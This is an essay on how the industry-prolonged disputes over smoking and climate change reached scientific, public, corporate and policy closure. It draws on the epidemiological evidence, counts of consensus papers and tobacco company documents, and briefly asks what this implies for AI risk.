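# How industry-prolonged controversies over tobacco and climate closed, and what that implies for AI risk

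## Two disputes and what it means for a dispute to close

Cigarette makers publicly disputed for nearly half a century that smoking causes lung cancer. Oil and coal companies, with their trade associations and political allies, did much the same with the finding that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. In both cases, most of the scientists working on the question had an answer long before the argument died down in newspapers, legislatures and courts, and in the United States the climate argument still continues. Historians, public health researchers and lawyers have since pieced together how the companies kept the disputes going, often from company documents released through lawsuits and leaks. The two cases have become the usual comparison for any industry suspected of playing down a danger, and critics of AI companies now make it too.

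### The two disputes in outline

In 1950 five research papers reported on the dangers of smoking, among them studies of lung cancer by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency collection on early warnings, reports that most of the medical establishment at first doubted or ignored the British result. By 1954 further studies, press coverage and falling sales had alarmed the cigarette companies into hiring the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies disputed this for more than thirty years, and from the 1970s to the 1990s they also disputed the harm from second-hand smoke. In 1998 they signed a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states,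 which released millions of pages of internal documents, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had defrauded the public about the harm their product does.

The climate dispute began later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body whose scientists review published research, issued its first assessment in 1990. Its second, in 1995, concluded that the balance of evidence pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate. During the 1990s, oil, coal and car companies paid for campaigns against that conclusion and against a treaty to cut emissions. In December 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its endangerment finding, a formal determination that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding was the basis for federal limits on car emissions. The EPA announced its repeal on 12 February 2026, effective 20 April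 (National Law Review, *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks*, 2026). By June, environmental and health groups were arguing in court that the agency had not followed adequate procedures (Chemnick, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, 2026).

### Manufactured doubt and honest dissent

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or exaggerates about a finding that threatens its business. The chronology in Bero's chapter describes the 1954 publicity campaign as an effort to "manufacture doubt" about smoking and lung cancer "without actually denying it". A company can keep selling cigarettes without convincing anyone that they are safe, as long as smokers and legislators believe that the experts are still arguing. Because research nearly always leaves something uncertain, the company can usually find something to dispute.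 Regulators act more readily when experts agree, so a visible controversy is likely to slow or stop a new rule.

Honest scientists use the same sentences. Many sound papers end with "More research is needed", and in 1950 that was a fair thing to say about smoking. Doll and Bradford Hill had run into a real puzzle two years earlier. Their first 156 interviews with patients showed a definite association between smoking and lung cancer but no link between cancer and inhaling, which is odd if smoke is the cause. Ronald Fisher, one of the most eminent statisticians of the century, cited that result for years in rejecting the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. A scientist who raised the inhaling puzzle in 1950 was doing the job properly, but a cigarette company that advertised it ten years later while keeping quiet about all the contrary evidence would have been practising selective sharing,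 which means publicising only the genuine results that favour one side. Selective sharing can mislead people without a single false statement.

So readers can't tell from the wording of a doubt where it came from. Bero suggests looking at who produces and spreads it, and offers questions for anyone facing data that seem controversial. Does the controversy exist only because research paid for by an interest group contradicts what everyone else finds? Does support for it come mainly from publications the group sponsors, or from low-quality studies? Do the press reports that keep it going rely on people with ties to the group? Is the group the only party presenting the contrary data to policymakers?

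The EPA's 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke is a test case for these questions. The agency received 107 submissions on its draft, and 69 of them called the conclusions invalid. People with ties to the tobacco industry sent 49 of the 69, so by a simple count most of the apparent disagreement came from one interested party. But the agency also improved its report in response to industry criticisms that Bero calls valid. The volume of comments probably delayed the report's release, so an objection can be correct and also serve to waste time. The other 20 hostile submissions came from people with no known tie to the industry, and honest disagreement is the obvious explanation for at least some of them.

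Industry bias is also hard to detect from a published paper. Bero reports that industry-funded studies in several fields tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, yet reviewers find no consistent difference in their methodological quality. The bias can enter through the choice of question, the conduct of the study or the decision whether to publish, and a reader of the finished paper sees none of this. The definition above also includes the word "deliberately", and intent is hard for outsiders to establish. Internal documents established it for tobacco, but most industries have never had to open their files on that scale.

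### How controversies end

Philosophers and sociologists were classifying how scientific disputes end before most of the tobacco papers came out. The standard collection is *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by Engelhardt and Caplan, which grew out of a project involving more than thirty scholars between 1978 and 1982. Its contributors worked from four public disputes: whether the drug Laetrile works against cancer, whether homosexuality is a disease, how to set workplace safety standards, and whether nuclear power is worth having. None of these disputes was only about facts, so the editors wanted a theory that also covered ethical, economic and political interests. H. Tristram Engelhardt used the word "closure" broadly, for any conclusion, ending or resolution of a controversy.

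Tom Beauchamp's opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), distinguishes five senses of "closure". *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* ("How do controversies end?"), by the philosopher of science Jordi Vallverdú (2005), describes each. Closure by sound argument comes when evidence and reasoning settle the question. Closure by consensus comes when the people involved accept that some of the results are good enough to stop on, though nobody has produced a conclusive argument. Procedural closure comes when they have completed a procedure they designed beforehand to end the matter, and it may leave some of them unpersuaded. A controversy dies a natural death when researchers drift away to newer problems and leave the old one unsolved. In closure by negotiation, which Vallverdú lists last, the parties strike a bargain that serves their various interests. This is presumably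 the fifth sense that Beauchamp singles out and builds into a policy for settling moral disputes. In all five senses closure is an outcome, and Beauchamp allows that a controversy can end without reaching the truth.

In the chapter after Beauchamp's, Ernan McMullin distinguishes only three endings, which Vallverdú also summarises. Evidence and argument *resolve* a controversy, outside factors such as a new law *close* it, or the participants *abandon* it, often by dying. McMullin uses "closure" only for endings that the evidence did not bring about, a narrower use than Engelhardt's. The broad sense is more useful for disputes that an industry has prolonged, because one dispute may end in several of these ways at once. In the smoking dispute, researchers reached their answer by argument and consensus. The 1998 settlement was a negotiation, mostly about money and marketing, and did not depend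 on whether smoking causes cancer. The 2006 judgment was reached through a procedure.

McMullin also says that, by definition, a scientific controversy exists only while substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. By that definition, the scientific controversy over smoking had ended by about 1964. The companies kept a dispute about the science going for the next three decades, though it was no longer a dispute among scientists. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards (1995) describe the same split in a survey of how social scientists study controversies. They associate with Engelhardt and Caplan the view that a continuing controversy is really two controversies, a cognitive one about knowledge and a social one about everything else. Scientific method can settle the cognitive controversy while the social one continues indefinitely, as happened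 with the fluoridation of drinking water.

Many sociologists of science reject this division. In their "constructivist" account, a scientific controversy closes because of pressures within the community that judges it, including its members' existing commitments and interests, and not through rigorous testing alone. In the dispute over vitamin C as a cancer treatment, they argue, Mayo Clinic researchers designed two trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should behave, and both came out negative. The dispute then ended, in this account, because the medical establishment denied Linus Pauling, the chemist who championed the vitamin, a platform for criticism and blocked further trials. Constructivists have to treat both sides symmetrically and explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.

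Martin and Richards point out that this rule, by treating two sides as equals, gives the opponents of orthodoxy more credibility than they would otherwise get. With an industry on the dissenting side, a strictly neutral analyst in 1965 would have given the cigarette companies the credibility they were paying Hill and Knowlton to obtain. The opposite policy, taking the majority view among scientists as given, fails whenever the majority is wrong and offers no help before a majority has formed. Constructivism is still useful here. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that controversies close when continuing to dissent takes more money and intellectual effort than the dissenters can supply. A rich industry can pay for both. This may be the simplest explanation of why these two disputes lasted so long, and it is compatible with the evidence having been decisive.

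### Four kinds of closure

Beauchamp and McMullin sort the endings of disputes by their causes. For tobacco and climate, it is more useful to sort them by who has stopped arguing, which gives four kinds. Scientific closure comes when researchers in the field stop treating the question as open. Public closure comes when a large, stable majority of people accepts the answer. A company concession comes when the industry publicly abandons its case against the answer. Policy closure comes when governments act on the answer through law or regulation and nobody reopens the matter.

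A dispute can close among scientists while the press still presents it as open. In 1986 both the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Bero and a colleague studied 180 North American newspaper articles on the research, published between 1981 and 1995, and found that 66% left readers with the impression of a continuing controversy. The share of articles concluding that the research was controversial stayed fairly constant over the period. About half of the articles cited tobacco industry officials, slightly more than cited independent scientists.

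Policy can also change when the science has not. The sociologist Allan Mazur counted a public controversy as closed once the authorities had settled on a political position, whatever the state of the research. Such positions do not always last. Vallverdú recounts that European governments banned the sweetener saccharin to protect their sugar revenues, allowed it during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it again between the wars. The repeal of the endangerment finding is somewhat similar. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), notes that the agency based its case on how much authority the Clean Air Act gives it and avoided a debate over climate science.

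In the United States the dates fall roughly as follows.

| Kind of closure | Smoking causes lung cancer | Human activity is warming the climate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific closure | Late 1950s to 1964 | Mid-1990s to early 2000s |
| Public closure | 1970s | Still open |
| Company concession | 1997 to 2000 | 1997 to late 2000s, incomplete |
| Policy closure | 1998 to 2009 | Still open (2009 finding rescinded in 2026) |

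Most of these dates are ranges because no single event marks closure. Companies conceded one at a time, starting in 1997 with Liggett, a small cigarette maker, and BP, the first of the oil majors to do so. The closing date for tobacco policy is the year Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, though weaker measures such as warning labels go back to the 1960s. A stricter threshold for a "large, stable majority" would move public closure on smoking about a decade later. The order of events is more certain than the dates, and it differs between the two disputes. Most Americans accepted that smoking causes cancer about twenty years before the main cigarette companies did. On climate, several of the largest oil companies conceded while many Americans were still disputing the issue, so a company concession evidently does not by itself produce public closure.

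AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, from injury to a single user to a catastrophe. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, fund much of the research on these harms, control outsiders' access to the systems and lead much of the public debate. Is that arrangement likely to produce manufactured doubt, as the cigarette and oil companies did, and for which harms? Could anyone recognise it while the dispute was still running? A historian of tobacco can check each company statement against the settled science. Many AI risks have no scientific closure yet, so it matters which of the tests that worked on tobacco can work without it, and whether lawsuits, disclosure rules or regulators could supply the missing evidence.

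## When scientists stopped disagreeing

To work out how long the cigarette and oil companies delayed anything, we first need to know when researchers had their answer. No single paper gives that date for either smoking or climate. The smoking research includes a series of studies, a serious objection to them and a reply to that objection. The climate literature is so large that people have resorted to counting the papers.

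### The first studies of smokers

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors put this down to better diagnosis, and others blamed exhaust fumes and the tar on new roads. *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun's short history of the early research, says that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers, at first leaned towards exhaust fumes and road tar as the cause.

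*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared patients who already had lung cancer with similar patients who did not, a design now called a case-control study. Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of cancer patients. Interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and age group with an illness other than cancer, usually in the same hospital. The study defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The men divided as follows:

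| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| With other diseases | 622 | 27 |

Almost every man in the sample smoked, so the two rows differ noticeably only in the last column. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 for lung cancer patients and 622 to 27 for the other patients. The ratio of these odds is about 14, which for a disease this rare is close to the relative risk, meaning the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers'. Thun gives the same number and points out that nobody in 1950 had the methods to calculate and interpret it. Readers instead saw percentages and a calculation that chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times.

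Wynder and Graham had published similar results in the United States four months earlier. Of their 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other male hospital patients of the same ages, the figures were 14.6% and 19.1%.

Interviewers can bias studies like these. Doll and Hill's interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. But the interviewers also believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer, because the hospitals had misdiagnosed them. If the interviewers were inflating the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers too. Instead, 17% of them were non-smokers, compared with 3% of the true cases, and their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

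The inhaling puzzle remained in the full results, but it was weaker. A slightly smaller share of the lung cancer patients than of the matched patients said they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%), and the gap disappeared when the lung cancer patients were compared with all the other patients. Doll and Hill reported the anomaly and still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing the disease.

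Thun attributes the medical profession's early doubts partly to the unfamiliar study design and partly to most doctors being smokers. The way to persuade them was to record people's smoking habits first, then wait to see who died of lung cancer. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor in Britain whose address the British Medical Association had, and got usable replies from 34,439 men. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004) recall in *Mortality in relation to smoking* that by 1954 the early deaths had confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers.

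The study ran for half a century. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports 1,052 deaths from lung cancer. The yearly rate was 16.9 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked, 68.8 among former cigarette smokers and 249.0 among current cigarette smokers. Among men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, it was 415.2. Current smokers died of the disease at nearly fifteen times the rate of men who had never smoked, close to the ratio of 14 in the 1950 table.

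### Fisher's hidden cause

Ronald Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but denied that smoking was the reason. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, an essay on how epidemiologists came to reason as they do, describes how some third factor might instead make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. Fisher could not identify this factor but thought it was inherited. If he was right, quitting would not lower a smoker's risk of lung cancer. More studies comparing smokers with nonsmokers would not settle the question, because the hidden trait would produce the same association in every one. A randomized experiment would settle it, but nobody could assign people at random to decades of smoking.

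The best reply came from the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and one trait does all the damage. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for people with the trait and *b* the lower risk for people without it. A fraction *p₁* of smokers have the trait and a smaller fraction *p₀* of non-smokers. Smokers will then seem to have *R* times the risk of non-smokers, where

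*R* = (*p₁a* + (1 − *p₁*)*b*) / (*p₀a* + (1 − *p₀*)*b*).

Rearranging this gives

*p₁*/*p₀* = *R* + (*b*/(*a p₀*)) × ((1 − *p₀*)*R* − (1 − *p₁*)).

The last bracket is always positive, because *R* is greater than 1 and non-smokers lack the trait more often than smokers do. So *p₁*/*p₀* must be at least *R*. If smokers have nine times the risk, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

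If 10% of non-smokers carried Fisher's trait, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. This ninefold difference is the minimum, and it is enough only if people without the trait almost never get lung cancer. If the trait multiplied the risk by ten, practically every smoker would have to carry it, but only about 1% of non-smokers could. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers in the data that Cornfield and colleagues used, so the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

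Researchers looked for other traits that might explain the link between smoking and cancer. One of Cornfield's co-authors, Abraham Lilienfeld, compared the personalities of smokers and non-smokers. The neurotic trait most closely tied to smoking was feeling like smashing things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers said they felt this way "Very often", compared with seven of 903 non-smokers, a ratio of 2.6. That difference was too small to explain a ninefold risk, even if the trait caused cancer.

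The argument shows how large a hidden cause would have to be, though it does not rule one out, and Fisher never found one that large. The British doctors' results later made the search harder, because men who had stopped smoking died of lung cancer far less often than men who carried on. Quitting does not remove an inherited trait, so to explain this result the trait would also have to be rarer in people who manage to quit.

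Cornfield and colleagues also made mistakes. They wrote in their abstract, quoted by Hymowitz (2012) in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*, that a hidden agent would have to be at least as strongly associated with *lung cancer* as cigarettes are. This is true, but Poole points out that their proof covered only the agent's association with *smoking*, and that the other half was proved only in later papers, the first in 1967. Poole's main complaint is that they preferred ratios to differences. In one large American study, lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 smokers each year, against 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers. For coronary heart disease the numbers were 879 and 516. The ratio for heart disease is only 1.7, but the difference is 363 deaths, nearly four times the difference for lung cancer.

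Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, looked at differences like these and said it was "quite incredible" that smoking should cause so many diseases. His observation was correct, but he drew the wrong conclusion, since smoking does cause most of them. Cornfield and colleagues, who were focused on lung cancer, treated the evidence on heart disease as weaker because the ratio was small. Poole suspects, but cannot show, that this delayed agreement about heart disease. The Surgeon General first called smoking a cause of heart disease without qualification in 1979.

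The date when scientists stopped disagreeing depends on the exact claim. Researchers agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fifteen years before they agreed that it causes heart disease, and they took longer still to agree on the full death toll. Doll and colleagues report that researchers still greatly underestimated the toll in the 1980s, because no group of people who had smoked heavily since youth had yet reached the end of its lifespan. A company that called the link with heart disease unproven in 1965 was agreeing with the Surgeon General's own advisers, but it had no such excuse for saying the same about lung cancer.

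### The reports of 1962 and 1964

By the late 1950s, official bodies were accepting that smoking causes lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council issued a statement on smoking and lung cancer in June 1957, and the health ministry gave its unambiguous support the same month. US Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer in 1957. Two years later, he said the evidence implicated smoking as the principal cause of the rise in the disease.

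*Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) quotes Lord Brain, president of the Royal College of Physicians in London, who turned down a request for a statement on smoking in 1956 because every doctor in the country must already know the work of Doll and Hill. Brain also doubted that the College should advise the public at all. A new president, Robert Platt, set up a committee in 1959, and its report came out in 1962. In Berridge's account, the report was new mainly in its audience, since doctors were now addressing the public and the government through the press and television. Brain's refusal helps date the agreement among doctors, because it shows that the head of a conservative medical body thought in 1956 that the facts were common knowledge in the profession, though doctors could have known of the work without accepting its findings.

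The U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964) had a different purpose. The Surgeon General had asked the ten scientists and physicians who wrote it to evaluate all the evidence and, if possible, reach definitive conclusions. They consulted the other side, and their acknowledgements thank Berkson, six cigarette companies, the head of the Tobacco Institute and the scientific director of the industry's research committee. They reviewed 29 case-control studies and seven prospective ones, all of which found the association.

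The committee said that statistics alone cannot prove a cause. It judged the association by five criteria: whether different kinds of study agree, how strong the association is, how specific it is to the disease, whether the exposure comes first, and whether the association fits with what else is known. To judge strength, it relied on Cornfield's argument, and it put the average smoker's risk at nine to ten times the non-smoker's. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the less extensive data for women pointed the same way. Agreement was still not unanimous, as the statistician K. A. Brownlee went on pressing Fisher's hypothesis in a critique of the report. But the critics had been heard and had no rival explanation supported by numbers. It seems fair to date the end of the scientific disagreement between 1957 and 1964, with the later date being more generous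 to the cigarette companies.

### How the IPCC's wording hardened

Climate scientists had no equivalent of the 1950 table. The physics of greenhouse gases was much older, and the open question was whether humans or natural variation had caused the measured warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has answered that question in every major assessment, so its wording shows roughly when scientists came to agree.

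| Assessment | Conclusion about human causation |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits the models but could also be natural; unequivocal detection is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate |
| 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is "likely" due to greenhouse gases (a 66% to 90% chance) |
| 2007 | The same is "very likely" (over 90%) |
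| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause since the mid-20th century (over 95%) |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

The IPCC's claim grew stronger along with its confidence, from some detectable human influence on the climate in 1995 to human responsibility for most of the recent warming in 2001. An oil company could have cited the panel in 1990 to call human causation unproven, and in 1996 it could still have said that the size of the human share was uncertain. After 2001 it would have found very little in the panel's reports to support either position.

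Governments, including oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line. This probably makes the wording more cautious than what most of the scientists would have written on their own, but it also makes the wording hard to dismiss as the view of a faction.

### Counting the papers

An assessment is still a committee's judgement, and critics of the IPCC said that its assessments hid disagreement among scientists. The historian Naomi Oreskes tested this in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004) by reading 928 abstracts, published between 1993 and 2003, that a database returned for "global climate change". Three quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that humans were causing most of the recent warming. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 disagreed. Benny Peiser, a British social anthropologist,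 repeated the search and said he had found 34 abstracts that rejected or doubted the consensus, but later conceded that some did not belong on the list. The more lasting objection is that acceptance by implication is a broad category. An economist who studies carbon taxes, for example, takes the cause of warming for granted without having any evidence about it.

John Cook and colleagues (2013) extended the exercise to 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, each rated by at least two volunteers. About two thirds took no position. Of the 4,014 that took one, 3,896 endorsed human causation, which is the source of the well-known 97% figure. Most of the raters came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, so the team also asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate them. About 1,200 replied, and 97% of the papers they rated as taking a position endorsed human causation.

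David Legates and colleagues (2013) objected that this mixes a weak claim with a strong one. Cook's team had rated only 64 abstracts as stating outright that humans are the main cause, and Legates's group accepted 41 of those. Dividing 41 by all 11,944 abstracts gives 0.3%, but this counts every paper that doesn't state a main cause as not agreeing. Researchers rarely restate what their field accepts, just as few biologists now explicitly endorse evolution. A fairer test applies the strict standard to both sides. Nine abstracts stated outright that humans cause less than half of the warming, so 64 of the 73 explicit abstracts, or 88%, named humans as the main cause. The economist Richard Tol estimated from inconsistencies in the ratings that Cook's consensus figure should have been nearer 91%. Cook's team answered that this would require about 300 dissenting papers that nobody could find.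 Tol did not dispute that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 3,000 of 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. They reported agreement above 99%, counting papers that took no position as part of the consensus. Excluding those papers, as Cook did, still gives about 99.5%.

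All of these counts show that dissent in the journals was rare, but they are a poor guide to when it became rare. Cook's endorsement rate rose only slightly over the 21 years, which would put agreement at 1991 or earlier, when the IPCC still thought human influence could not be told apart from natural variation. The mismatch probably arises because Cook counted implied endorsements, and people were writing about how to cut emissions well before others had shown that the warming was under way. The IPCC's wording between 1995 and 2001 is a better guide to the date.

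### Measuring agreement without asking what papers say

Every count of abstracts depends on someone's judgment of what each one means. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman described a measure that doesn't require this judgment. It builds on Latour's idea of the black box, a claim that researchers have accepted and now cite without re-examining it. While researchers still dispute a claim, they should split into camps whose members mostly cite one another.

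The procedure starts with a search for all the papers on a topic, such as smoking and cancer. Each paper becomes a point, and each citation becomes a line between two points. A computer then sorts the points into communities so that as many lines as possible run within communities rather than between them. A quantity called modularity measures how much this division matters. It is the share of all citations that fall within communities, minus the share that would fall there if the same papers cited at random.

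Suppose two equal camps have 100 citations in all. If 50 fall inside each camp and none run between them, each camp has half the total, where chance would give it a quarter. Each exceeds chance by 0.25, so modularity is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If 25 fall inside each camp and 50 run between them, each has the quarter that chance predicts, and modularity is zero. Shwed and Bearman adjust for the size of the network and repeat the calculation for successive periods. A lasting fall in the adjusted figure means that the camps no longer shape who cites whom.

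Shwed and Bearman first tested their method on accepted findings, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Their 2012 paper, *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describes three patterns. Climate research follows a spiral, in which each answer quickly raises new questions in new areas, so divisions form and dissolve as the field moves on. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to the same questions. Work on vaccines and autism is flat, because researchers are answering outside critics and are not really divided among themselves.

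According to the summary of the project's National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on the database Grantome, the smoking literature unexpectedly divided again in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General's report. The project's researchers used interviews to trace the division to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette, a goal the cigarette companies also pursued. Taken at face value, this account would move scientific closure from 1964 to the end of the 1970s or later.

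That reading seems wrong. A chemist who tries to remove carcinogens from cigarette smoke already believes they are there. Such researchers could form a separate camp, citing one another about filters and tar, without disputing that ordinary cigarettes cause cancer. They may well have disagreed with others about a different question, how safe a cigarette could be made.

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark made the related criticism in 2012 that Shwed and Bearman's method treats every citation alike, whether it supports the cited paper or attacks it. Two groups that often cited each other's work to criticise it would therefore look like a single community in agreement. The critics proposed marking each citation as positive or negative. Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in their method, and that someone with expertise would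 have to read and label the citations. They had set out to avoid relying on expert judgement because each side in a public dispute has its own experts.

Both points have merit. Labelling does require expert judgement, which lets people dispute the choice of expert. But the unlabelled measure cannot by itself distinguish disagreement from a division of labour, and Shwed and Bearman needed interviews to find out what the 1970s division was about. They also relied on an accepted view of which questions were closed to choose their test cases. Their measure works best as a check on a date established by other means. For smoking, the studies and the two reports are better evidence of when scientists stopped disagreeing.

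None of these methods can explain why the public took longer. The grant summary describes disagreement among scientists as minor over climate and surprisingly large over smoking. Yet Americans accepted the finding about cigarettes more readily than the one about climate, the opposite of what we would expect if public doubt simply followed scientific doubt. Cornfield and colleagues had suggested another explanation in 1959. They wrote that people would generally have regarded the same evidence as beyond dispute if it had concerned a new product without a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it.

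## What the companies' own files show

The cigarette companies organised that persuasion and kept records of it. Lawsuits forced them to release the records, so historians can read what executives, chemists and lawyers wrote to one another while their companies reassured the public. Far fewer oil company documents have come out, mostly through leaks, journalists and congressional subpoenas.

### Hill and Knowlton's plan

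Late in 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague, Adele Croninger, reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed skin cancer. Until then the evidence against cigarettes had come mostly from comparing groups of people, and doctors who distrusted statistics could ignore it. In mid-December the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The firm's staff noted that the executives wanted an entirely "pro-cigarettes" campaign and were convinced the charges had no sound scientific basis. If the executives were sincere, their companies were not yet hiding something they knew.

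John Hill, the head of the firm, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024). They would amplify the scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research, and so create controversy among scientists.

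On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that there was no proof cigarettes were one. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research led by a scientist of national repute.

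Most of the scientific claims were defensible at the time, because official bodies began to accept that smoking causes lung cancer only in 1957. The statement of belief is more doubtful. Eleven months earlier Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But one chemist's reading of the literature does not establish what the directors believed. The more damaging comparison is between the promise of research and what the companies did with it over the next thirty years.

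The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill and Knowlton supplied its executive secretary and handled its publicity. In 1954 the committee sent more than 170,000 American doctors a booklet of statements by scientists who doubted the case against cigarettes, a clear example of selective sharing. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought heredity was central to cancer. Many of the committee's grants went to university researchers studying heredity, viruses, cell biology and other subjects not closely related to cigarette smoke.

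Much of this research was good. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), call it "distracting" science because it drew attention to other causes of cancer and heart disease. They point out that peer review offers no protection against such work, because it can be technically sound. True findings about other causes make smoking look like only one possible cause among many. The grants also won the companies respected academic allies and let the companies tell reporters that they were waiting for the answer like everybody else.

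Company scientists have also published a lot, though little of it on health. Braun and colleagues examined 8,077 articles published up to January 2022 with at least one author at a tobacco company. Chemistry was the most common subject, while public health and cancer research each made up barely 1% of the subject labels. Cigarette makers need chemists, so these figures alone don't show that anyone was avoiding the health questions, and the internal documents are better evidence of that.

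### What company scientists and lawyers knew

The contrast is clearest when private and public statements come from about the same time.

| Years | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Teague tells Reynolds that clinical studies tend to confirm the link with lung cancer | The companies say there is no proof that cigarettes are a cause |
| 1955–56 | Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, identifies cancer-causing hydrocarbons in the smoke of Camel cigarettes | Little says on television that nobody has found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes or their smoke |
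| 1970–71 | A research manager at Gallaher, a British cigarette maker, judges that an experiment on smoking dogs makes it highly likely that smoke causes lung cancer in people | Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, says on television that the industry does not believe cigarettes are hazardous |

By 1962 Rodgman was telling Reynolds that the evidence against cigarette smoke was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He added that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer. In 1963 executives at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, discussed sharing their parent company's nicotine research with the Surgeon General's advisers but decided against it.

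The private statements in the table come from scientists, and the public ones from executives and spokespeople, sometimes at other companies. A company's chairman may honestly disagree with its chemists. The lawyers' behaviour is more telling. A smoker who sued could use a company's own experiments to prove that it had known of the danger, so lawyers began to decide which experiments the company would do, where, and who would see the results. Gilmore and colleagues describe this as covert science, which lawyers controlled so that they could hide the findings.

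In 1970 Reynolds abruptly closed its biological laboratory in North Carolina, where staff had been exposing animals to smoke, and dismissed 26 people. Around the same time Philip Morris acquired a laboratory in Cologne, which the company's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, had recommended for work that it was "reluctant to do in this country". At the Council for Tobacco Research, industry lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects" without going through the scientific board, partly to find and prepare expert witnesses. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer, Kendrick Wells, proposed marking sensitive biological studies as "deadwood" and shipping them out of the country.

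This evidence shows that the people managing the companies' legal risk expected further research to hurt the companies. That is hard to reconcile with the public position that only further research could settle the question. The evidence doesn't prove that every executive accepted the science, because a cautious lawyer might suppress even an ambiguous result.

### "Doubt is our product"

The most quoted document in the tobacco files is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for an advertising campaign. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, "since it is the best means of competing" with the facts already in people's minds. The author believed that the public had largely decided cigarettes were harmful, and wanted to re-establish a controversy. The author also admitted that the company could offer nothing stronger than doubt, because it had no information to support a claim that cigarettes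 were good for anyone.

The passage is very clear evidence that the method was to create a controversy. It is less clear evidence that the company knew it was selling a deadly product, though people often read the famous line as a confession of that. The writer hoped that a controversy would create an opening to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", as if the industry had an honest case that nobody would listen to.

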